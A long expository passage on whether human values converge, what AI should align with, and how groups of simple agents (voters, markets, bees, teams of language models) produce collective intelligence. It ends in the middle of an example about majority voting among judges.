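A better-informed Dana would know why she has her values. Natural selection probably explains a lot of them. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and so did people who returned favours and resented cheats. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argued that this is a problem for anyone who believes in moral facts independent of what people think. Selection favoured judgements that helped people reproduce, whether or not they were true, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our judgements matched the moral facts.

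Selection also shaped people's eyesight, but that gives us no reason to doubt that cliffs are real, because people who failed to see cliffs fell off them. The same defence doesn't seem to work for moral judgements, since it is hard to see how failing to notice a moral fact would by itself have killed anyone. David Enoch has a better reply. He suggests that survival is usually good. If so, selection would have pushed people's judgements towards the truth without their needing to detect it. This removes the coincidence, but it relies on the judgement that survival is usually good, which selection would have given us whether or not it was true.

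Peter Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use the argument more selectively. They think evolution gives us reason to distrust some intuitions, such as the strong reaction against pushing the man in front of the trolley, and to rely more on impartial reasoning. But impartial concern also has a history. If an evolutionary origin discredits a value, Singer and Greene need to show that impartial concern has a different kind of origin, or some support that the other intuitions lack.

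Michael Dale and Bradford Saad apply these arguments to AI in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They argue that the origins of human values make it harder to state what AI should align with, limit which solutions would be acceptable, and make solutions harder to carry out. An AI that copies people's judgements would also copy any distortions in them, while one that accepts a debunking argument might discard values that people want to keep. They suggest a "parliament" that gives each moral outlook influence in proportion to its credibility, so that no single argument about evolution decides everything.

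If no independent moral facts exist, learning where a value came from doesn't show that it is false. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a physical explanation of why someone calls a thing valuable doesn't make the thing less valuable. The explanation may even give people a reason to protect the value. If love, humour and fairness depend on the particular history of one species, an AI with a different history may never develop them by itself. But hostility towards outsiders also has an evolutionary history, and few people want to preserve that. People can learn from evolutionary history which of their values would be hard to replace, but they have to use other values to decide which ones to protect, so two people could learn the same history and decide differently.

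### Whether different people would agree

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a future close to the best possible one is a narrow target, because a future could be wonderful in most respects and still lose most of its potential value through one moral mistake. People might reach it anyway if most of those with power came to hold the correct moral view and cared enough to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, and think it is unlikely.

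People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once people can pursue their final aims directly, just as Dana's accounts of a good life diverged once she could take the bliss drug. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move further apart as they do more, like two walkers who leave the same spot and are still close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles.

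A simple model shows that whether longer reflection leads people to agree or disagree depends on whether anything pulls their views together. Suppose two people's views start at the same point, and each round of reflection moves each view one unit in a random direction. The views are typically about 14 units apart after 100 rounds and 141 units apart after 10,000. Now suppose that good arguments also pull both views a tenth of the way towards a common point in every round. The two views then typically stay about 3 units apart, however long the people reflect.

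#### What history shows

Past agreement might be evidence of such a pull. Smith argued that people have come to agree on moral questions that once divided them, and that this gives us some reason to expect more agreement. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that a trend towards agreement isn't enough to support moral realism, and that anyone who appeals to convergence needs to give an actual history of how it happened.

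Agreement on a moral question is good evidence of what people would conclude on reflection only if it came from good reasons, as the abolition of slavery shows. Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Campaigners used arguments that slave owners found hard to answer without giving up principles they claimed to hold, so abolition looks like a result of reflection. But the enslaved people of what is now Haiti had already ended slavery there by revolt, and many other countries gave up the slave trade under British pressure. Historians also disagree about how far economic interest explains Britain's decision. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery had become less profitable to Britain, while Seymour Drescher argued in 1977 that Britain acted against its economic interests. Abolition was a great moral improvement on either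 account.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention other agreements that followed pressure. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They also suggest that liberal values might have spread because of who won particular wars, or because those values suit industrial economies. Neither cause would necessarily continue in a world with very advanced AI. Some past progress also happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and digital minds wouldn't if their designers had made them content with servitude.

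More recent evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults about subjects such as divorce, religion and what children should learn. An analysis of 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds covered 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each question, it measured the spread of countries' average answers. That spread tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last rounds, it grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. The result also held among countries that took part in at least five rounds, so it wasn't just due to new countries joining.

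Much of the growth came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest, while neighbouring countries became more alike. The growth also slowed, and a fixed group of 33 countries showed no clear difference between the 2000s and the 2010s.

Societies can move in the same direction and still grow further apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canada's average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 in 2000 to 0.74 about twenty years later, while Hong Kong's rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more accepting, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Hong Kong may be heading for the same level more slowly, or it may settle at a different one. The two places had similar incomes throughout, so wealth alone doesn't explain the gap. Still, these are ordinary survey answers, and nobody knows what the same people would say if they knew more and thought longer. The survey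 is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that trade and growth automatically make the world's values alike than against the idea that people's moral views would converge under ideal conditions.

#### Wealth and better advice

Advanced AI might change this by making people much richer and better advised. The argument from wealth is that selfish wants are easier to satisfy than generous ones. Suppose Dana values another pound spent on herself at 100 divided by the number of pounds she already spends on herself, and always values a pound given away at 0.001. With £50,000 a year, she keeps it all. With £10 million, she spends £100,000 on herself and gives away 99%.

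But selfish wants needn't run out. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or a larger monument than a rival's. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Even people who turn to causes beyond themselves might choose misguided ones.

AI advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. Very careful reasoners might also defer to each other, treating their own moral intuitions as weak evidence compared with everyone else's. But people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or may not want to act on the advice. And deferring makes sense only if everyone is trying to answer the same question.

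#### With and without moral facts

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not such a shared question exists. If there are moral facts, people are more likely to discover the same ones. But the facts may be very strange, and people may not care about them. Hume held that moral beliefs can't motivate people by themselves. If he was right, everyone could agree on the moral facts and still ignore them. If he was wrong, people might avoid learning moral facts that would make them act against their own interests.

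If there are no such facts, people can act on their own reflective values, but there is less reason to expect those values to match. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give to intuitions and how far to let their views move from where they started.

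MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument casts doubt on a common middle position, that humans would agree with each other after reflection but aliens and AI systems wouldn't agree with them. They think the values humans share are too vague to lead everyone to the same specific view. If something about the world led humans to agree, such as unusually strong arguments for one view, it would probably lead other reasoners to that view too.

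Three things could also prevent a good outcome, even if people would agree under better conditions. Competition could determine the future without anyone choosing it, false ideas could spread because they are catchy, or early decisions could become permanent before people had time to reflect.

*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes some objections in its summary and discussion. One reader suggested that people who are richer, happier and less damaged by their childhoods have more capacity to think about ethics, and that a few people who sincerely look for moral truth could slowly persuade everyone else. Moorhouse partly agreed, but answered that for the very rich, ethics still competes with other ways to spend their time, and that the most persuasive views may not be the best ones. The reader replied that even if persuasiveness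 and truth were unrelated, a few people looking for the truth would push everyone slightly towards it. That seems right, as long as there is a moral truth to find and the important decisions aren't made before that push has an effect.

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, needs less agreement than a near-best future does, so none of this refutes it. If nearly everyone's extrapolated values opposed famine and painful disease, his system could act on that and leave the rest open. Disagreement would be a problem only if the system had to choose one detailed future for everyone.

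### Trade between people who still disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial convergence, in which only some people reach the correct view and then bargain with the rest. Suppose most people want a pleasant human civilisation, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever in the universe it occurs. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other reachable galaxies, both would get nearly everything they want.

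Groups can also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, and each takes half the resources, each gets about half of what it could have had. If they instead create a society whose members are both blissful and wise, each might get 90%. AI could help by finding such bargains and making contracts that nobody can break.

Trade works less well if both sides always want more. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy with their own idea of the best thing, one group's gain is the other's loss. Such conflicts may be common in a very rich world, because people will already have satisfied the wants that are easy to satisfy. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. For example, two believers who each want all worship to go to their own god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

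Threats could be worse than failed trades. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Even if he pays, she has taken resources he would have used well. If she carries out some of her threats, the harm may outweigh much of the good trade achieves, particularly on moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness.

Trade also requires that somebody with the correct view has something to trade. If 1% of people hold that view, a ruling group of ten people chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. If the group did include one, people with the correct view could hold much more than 1% of the world's power. But if a small share is enough to get most of what matters through trade, this extra power adds little, while having no share at all loses a great deal. Real rulers are also unlikely to be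 a random sample, since people who seek power may have worse values than average. Majority rule is risky too, because a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be, leaving aside futures with vast amounts of suffering. But as Moorhouse points out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a future could achieve a tiny fraction of the best possible value and still be far better than the world today. The guess also depends heavily on how few possible futures come close to the best one, which people with different moral views dispute.

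A critic in the same thread accepts that the target is narrow but questions whether people should aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare humanity to a ship looking for a small island. The critic would rather improve the ship, by reforming institutions and even people's moral psychology, so that it keeps moving to better waters even if it never finds the island. Much of what MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend, such as preventing threats and keeping power spread out, would serve both aims. The two approaches conflict when an improvement available now would rule out something much better later. An advantage of the critic's approach is that people can often agree a change is an improvement without agreeing on the best possible world.

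## How simple systems produce intelligent collective behaviour

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on a single AI that understands people better than they understand themselves. But a group can do things that none of its members could do alone, or even explain. Antikythera's chapter *Evolutionary Transition* describes a 2006 study in which most people couldn't correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, even if they owned and often rode one. Yet factories make millions of bicycles a year, because many people each know a small part of the job. *Evolutionary Transition* concludes that humanity is already superintelligent as a group, while individual people are only "smart-ish".

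How well such a group can pursue any goal depends on how its members interact as well as on how clever they are.

### Emergence and orchestration

Emergent collective behaviour is group-level order that no member plans or represents. A footpath across a lawn is a simple example. Each person who takes the short cut flattens the grass a little, which makes the route slightly more inviting to the next person, and after a few months there is a path that nobody designed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) look for population-wide coordination among language models that comes from local interactions, without a central institution.

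Getting a particular result from a group takes orchestration, which means choosing the group's rules, roles and communication channels. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) lists the main choices for a team of AI agents: which agents can message each other, how to combine their outputs, whether a coordinator can overrule the rest, what the agents remember between rounds and when they stop. Engineers often call the coordinator the "orchestrator", but a designer can also orchestrate a group that has no coordinator, for example by writing the rules of an auction. The resulting prices are emergent, since nobody sets them.

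### Voting

The simplest way to combine many judgements is a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out. The theorem covers a choice between two answers, such as guilty or innocent. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

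Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters this rises to about 75%, and with 101 it rises to about 98%. On average, 60.6 of the 101 are right, and the number is usually within about five of that, so it seldom falls below the 51 needed for a majority.

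By the same arithmetic, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of the 101 is right about 2% of the time. Copying does less damage but is harder to notice. If voters who are each right 60% of the time think for themselves half the time and all copy one member the other half, the majority is right about 98% of the time when they think for themselves and 60% when they copy, or 79% overall. Adding a million voters would raise this only to 80%.

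Real voters rarely copy each other so completely, but they often see the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this creates a basic tension between competence and independence. Suppose 101 technicians examine the same slides for signs of disease. On 80% of the slides the evidence is good, and each technician is right 70% of the time. On the other 20%, a stain makes healthy tissue look diseased, and each is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each technician is right 60% of the time. The majority gets nearly all the good slides right and nearly all the stained ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, compared with 98% if the technicians' errors were independent.

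The technicians are competent across all the slides but not independent, because they are wrong about the same ones. If we consider only the stained slides, they may be independent but they aren't competent, so Condorcet's two assumptions don't hold together in either case. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion, which many jury theorems reach, that huge groups are infallible. Copies of one language model have the same problem, because averaging over a model's attempts doesn't remove the mistakes it makes consistently.

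### Markets

Voters all consider the same question. In a market, each person needs to know only their own situation, and their trades can still benefit the group.

Suppose Dana would pay up to £100 to get out of a Saturday shift, and two colleagues would pay up to £80 and £40 to get out of theirs. Three other technicians would take a shift for at least £30, £50 and £90. The total gain is largest if Dana and the colleague who would pay £80 give their shifts to the technicians who would accept £30 and £50. Getting out of the two shifts is worth £180, and the technicians need at least £80 to take them, so the total gain is £100, whatever prices they agree. But nobody knows anyone else's limit. If Dana deals with the technician who wants £90, that trade gains only £10. The best remaining trade gains £50, and the last two people can't agree on a price. The total gain is then £60 out of a possible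 £100, so the market is 60% efficient.

The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how clever traders have to be to do well in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993). They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and trade as soon as a bid meets an offer. Some of the traders were computer programs that picked prices at random, with no memory, strategy or information about what the others were doing. In one version, the programs could name any price. In another, they had to stay within their budgets, so a buyer couldn't bid more than an item was worth to it and a seller couldn't accept less than its cost. Business students traded in the same markets.

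Averaged over five markets, the unrestricted programs achieved about 78% of the possible gains, the programs with budgets 98.7%, and the students 97.6%. It is surprising that random traders with budgets did about as well as people. The students' average was lower mainly because they reached only about 90% in one market, so it would be wrong to conclude that random traders are better.

This is mostly because traders with budgets can't lose money, so every trade adds to the total, and because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first. For example, Dana can make high bids that her colleague with a £40 limit can't, and the technician who wants £90 can never undercut the other two.

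Later critics narrowed the result. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the random traders' average price was close to the price economic theory predicts only when the supply and demand curves were fairly symmetrical. In other markets, prices could be far off, and traders needed some simple learning to correct them. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat argued in 2007 that refusing to trade at a loss is already a form of individual rationality, so Gode and Sunder hadn't shown that a market can replace it. That seems right, because each program followed one sensible rule. The traders also needed a well-designed auction for that rule to produce an efficient outcome.

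### Local signals

When a honeybee colony divides, a swarm of about 10,000 bees settles on a branch and has to find a new home within a few days. It chooses one without prices or anyone counting votes. The biologist Thomas Seeley, who studied the process for decades, describes it in *Honeybee Democracy* (2010).

A few hundred scout bees search the area for hollow trees. A scout that finds one flies back and dances, and other scouts can work out the tree's direction and distance from the dance. The better the site, the more circuits of the dance she performs. Some of the bees that follow her dance inspect the site, and if they like it, they dance for it too.

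Each scout goes back to her site several times and dances about 15 circuits fewer after each trip, until she stops. This exaggerates differences in quality between sites. Suppose a scout from a good site begins with 90 circuits and a scout from a mediocre one begins with 45. The first performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, and the second performs 45 + 30 + 15 = 90. The good site starts with twice as much dancing but ends up with three and a half times as much, and the difference grows as the recruits begin to dance. Because every scout eventually stops, a site also loses support unless new scouts keep inspecting and approving it.

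The swarm starts preparing to leave when roughly 20 to 30 scouts, a quorum, are at one site together, even if the dancers don't all agree. These scouts return and signal to the other bees to warm up for flight. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this by putting five equally good nest boxes close together, so that the scouts spread out among them. A quorum took longer to form at any one box, and the swarms took off later. A small quorum risks choosing a worse site too quickly, while a large one leaves the swarm exposed to the weather for longer.

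With this method, a swarm can pick the best of several sites even though few scouts visit more than one. Seeley and Susannah Buhrman took five swarms to an island and offered each one good nest box and four mediocre ones. Four of the five swarms chose the good box, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they chose at random.

The scouts also avoid the copying that weakens a jury. They rely on each other to decide where to look, but they inspect a site for themselves before they dance for it. In a 2009 computer model, Christian List, Christian Elsholtz and Seeley found that a swarm needs both habits to choose well and quickly. Army ants follow the trail of the ants in front, and sometimes this copying without independent checks kills them. In 1944 the biologist T. C. Schneirla described a group whose trail had closed into a loop, where the ants marched in a circle until most of them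 were dead.

### Dividing work and correcting errors

A swarm has to make one good choice, but many useful jobs are long chains of steps in which a single mistake spoils everything after it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around this for one puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Earlier research found that leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, then failed completely as the number rose.

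Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves and gave each move to new copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without a reasoning mode. Each copy saw only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and answered with the next move and the resulting position. Several copies voted on each move until one answer was *k* votes ahead. The position in that answer became the starting point for the next move.

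To see why this helps, suppose each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, then turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new series ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ. The same is true of every such pair, so this factor gives the odds that the right answer wins, and

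P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

With 99% accuracy, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 99, so each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds by 99.

| Required lead (*k*) | Odds that a step is right | Errors expected in a million steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 102 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.03 | 36% |
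| 4 | About 96 million to 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead from three to four increases the average number of votes per step from about 3.1 to about 4.1, which is enough to turn a likely failure into a near-certain success. A lead of five would give about a 90% chance of completing a billion steps. The method can scale this far because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

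In the real experiment, the model made far fewer errors than 1 in 100, so a lead of three was enough. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. Using a small model also saved money, because stronger models cost more per call and weren't accurate enough to justify the price.

#### Where the method could fail

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, and the experiment came close to breaking this assumption. Most steps needed only a few votes, but one took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning went wrong, its answer was often very long or in the wrong format. They discarded these answers and ran the model again, even when they could have guessed the intended answer. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

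A single bad step can ruin the chain. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one of the million steps. If an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the right answer wins that step about 16% of the time, so the task fails at least 84% of the time. Requiring a larger lead would make this worse, for the same reason that adding jurors makes a jury less accurate when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

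The researchers also supplied the strategy, so no copy had to work out how to solve the puzzle, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the same job perfectly. The experiment shows that many unreliable agents can carry out a known plan very reliably, but not that they can come up with one. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early tests on multiplication, in which some agents proposed ways to split up the problem and others voted on them. They leave open whether people can divide most important problems into steps this small, and it isn't obvious that anyone could divide Dana's choice about Tom this way.

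### When more agents help and when they get in the way

Meyerson and colleagues could use as many votes as they needed. Kim and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison by giving groups and individuals the same resources. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task, in 260 combinations. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents debated each other. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct discussion. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together.

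The table shows average success rates for single agents and for whichever kind of team did best.

| Task | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

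The best team for financial analysis did 80.8% better than the single agent, while the worst team for Minecraft did 70.0% worse. Averaged over every kind of team and task, teams performed about the same as the single agent (−0.3%).

The difference seems to depend on whether the agents can work at the same time. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at how the business operates, and the coordinator can then combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent makes a wall in three steps. It looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up much of its budget on messages about the job.

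Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination takes just as much effort. This rule of thumb matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the software and command-line tests. But on the office tasks, a team did slightly better even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The statistical evidence for the exact threshold also weakens once the researchers account for having only six kinds of task.

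The study's error growth factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, estimate how much extra computation went into failures of coordination. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent. The independent teams' results are also not evidence against Condorcet's theorem, because the teams never voted. A program joined their answers without comparing them, so any wrong answer became part of the result.

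Because the computing budget was fixed, each new agent left less computation for the others. The researchers estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 rounds of reasoning, compared with 7 for a single agent. A company willing to pay for more computation might get more from a large team than these results suggest. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which performance levelled off or fell as the number of agents grew, and attributes this to repeated work, too little variety and coordination overhead. The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

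### Whether a group has an intelligence of its own

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether the same is true of groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and in the first of the paper's two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores.

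This factor was only weakly correlated with the members' intelligence: 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest individual score. It was more closely related to how evenly members shared the talking and how well they read emotions from photographs of people's eyes. If that is right, someone who wants a more capable group should pay as much attention to how its members treat each other as to how clever they are.

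Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for most of the differences between groups. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether a general factor existed. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups from 22 studies, much more data than the critics had. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' skill did. However, several of these researchers had also carried out the original work. Ability and interaction probably both matter, with their relative importance depending on the tasks and on how much the members differ in ability.

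### Faults that no member has

A group can also have biases that its members don't. Flint Ashery and colleagues created populations of 24 agents, all running the same language model. In each game, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five games but didn't know that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population still settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, each made up of many games between different pairs. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

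The letters were equally good, so each should have won equally often, but some won much more than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M. In its first game, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, no different from chance, but populations of these agents favoured M.

The bias appeared only once the agents had memories, so testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed it. An agent that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against another partner's M, chose M in its third game 85% of the time. If the agents had been unbiased, those with the opposite history would have chosen Q equally often, but they did so only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, the chance of choosing M in the third game was about 56%. Each agent that leaned towards M made M a slightly better choice for its next partner, so the bias grew until the whole population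 used M.

Stubborn agents could also overturn a convention the rest had already adopted. In one population of 48 agents, a single stubborn agent (2%) was enough to displace the weaker letter. With another model, it took 67% to displace the stronger one.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agreement was spontaneous. They argue that a rule in the simulation's code makes agents likely to repeat a successful letter, and that the models may have learned about such games from published research. When they described the game to a range of models, most correctly identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same letter as the best move after a success.

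*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that this strategy works for two players but can delay agreement in a population, because different pairs begin with different letters. When asked, all the models also described the game as having one opponent. And knowing the game would give an agent no reason to prefer M to Q. The reply is convincing about the bias, which is the more important result for anyone designing a group of agents. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing letters is very different from making decisions that affect people.

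### Drexler's AI services

The idea of building very capable AI out of many limited parts is older than today's language models. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, set it out at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought people could develop advanced AI as a growing range of services, and were wrong to picture it as a single agent with its own goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited resources and then stop. One might design a bridge, a second might check the design and a third might estimate the cost. Services would also develop new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one system being in charge. In his view, the services together could do anything a superintelligent agent could.

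A common objection was that a general system would outperform a collection of narrow ones. What a system learns from one task can help with another, and a system that can act for itself can use the next service without waiting for someone to connect it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had made the point about acting independently in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016).

Events since then have partly supported both sides. Developers found that general training works very well, and one language model can now design, check and estimate, which reduces the need for a separate system for each task. Companies also sell agents that work for hours on loosely defined jobs, which is closer to what Drexler's critics expected. But developers often get better results from these models by dividing the work as Drexler proposed, with different instructions, tools and limits for each part.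 Meyerson and colleagues divided the work further than almost anyone, since each of their agents made one move and then stopped.

The parts of such a system are usually copies of one model, or of a few models that learned from much the same text, so Drexler's bridge designer and bridge checker might make the same mistake. Using different models to avoid this has so far helped only a little. When Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain seems to have come from their stronger members.

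## Whether collectives of simple systems can improve wellbeing

The bees, traders and language models that did well in groups never had to work out what was worth doing. Natural selection gave the bees their standard for a good home, and researchers chose the puzzles, the markets and the scores. A group can therefore be very capable without improving anyone's wellbeing.

Some people still hope that collectives of simple systems could let us avoid the problem of values. Their main premise comes from an essay by HTEC, which argues that a mind far beyond ours could adopt a human value unchanged only if the value were clear and stable enough to survive reinterpretation. HTEC doubts that human values meet this condition, but still hopes for a single benevolent superintelligence. Someone who accepts the premise could put their hope in collectives instead.

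If no coherent set of human values exists, nobody can give one to a superior mind, and trying to might impose one group's mistakes on everyone. So people should build many limited systems. One might book appointments, another check labels, and a third find cheap electricity. Each would do a job that people can understand and check, and none would need a theory of the good life. People would choose the rules under which these systems trade, vote and correct each other, and would change the rules when the results were bad. Nobody plans the variety of food in a large city, but most people can find a dinner they like. Perhaps wellbeing could arise in the same way, even while people keep disagreeing about how to live.

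Under this proposal, a mistake in one limited system usually does less harm than a mistake in a mind that runs everything, and people can replace that system. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that many agents may be easier to govern than one, because overseers can watch and regulate what passes between agents, while the reasoning inside a single mind is hard to see.

### The choice of values moves into the rules

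Suppose Dana's hospital uses a group of simple programs to assign its appointments. Under one set of rules, 95 of every 100 patients wait one week and the other five wait 21 weeks. Under another, everyone waits three weeks. The first set has a shorter average wait (two weeks), but its longest wait is seven times as long. The programs don't evaluate fairness, but whoever picks the rules has to decide how much the five patients who wait longest matter.

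The hospital also has to decide what counts as success, which in effect means choosing a theory of wellbeing. Programs adjusted to raise patients' satisfaction scores may end up giving antibiotics to everyone who asks for them. Programs adjusted to keep people alive as long as possible may keep dying patients in treatment that makes them miserable.

So the proposal still requires people to choose values. It may make the choices smaller and easier to reverse, and different hospitals can choose differently. But people who share a hospital or a planet have to make some choices together.

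### When consistent people form an inconsistent group

An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, turns many people's preferences or judgements into one for the group. Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also found that majority voting can produce incoherent group preferences even when every voter's own preferences are coherent. Suppose Dana, Maya and Tom have to advise the hospital on how to spend a grant.

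| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | More nurses | A new scanner | Longer opening hours |
| Maya | A new scanner | Longer opening hours | More nurses |
| Tom | Longer opening hours | More nurses | A new scanner |

Dana and Tom prefer nurses to the scanner. Dana and Maya prefer the scanner to longer hours. Maya and Tom prefer longer hours to nurses. The group therefore has circular preferences, although none of its members do.

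Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the group first votes between nurses and the scanner, nurses win and then lose to longer hours. If it starts with the scanner and longer hours, the scanner wins and then loses to nurses. If it starts with longer hours and nurses, longer hours win and then lose to the scanner. When every ranking is equally likely, three voters with three options produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time, and cycles become more common with more options.

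The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, who each have a complete and transitive ranking. Arrow's theorem, published in 1951 and later refined, says that no rule for turning their rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking meets all four of these conditions:

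- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group prefers X to Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference.

Points systems can violate the third condition. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, all three options above tie on three points. Suppose Dana then moves the scanner from second place to last. Longer hours now gets four points and beats nurses, even though Dana still prefers nurses to longer hours and nobody else has changed their ranking.

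#### Three judges

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. Suppose the hospital dismisses Tom and he goes to court. By law, the dismissal is valid if he hid his mistake and the hospital gave him a fair hearing, and otherwise it isn't.

| | Did Tom hide the mistake? | Was the hearing fair? | Is the dismissal valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
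| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

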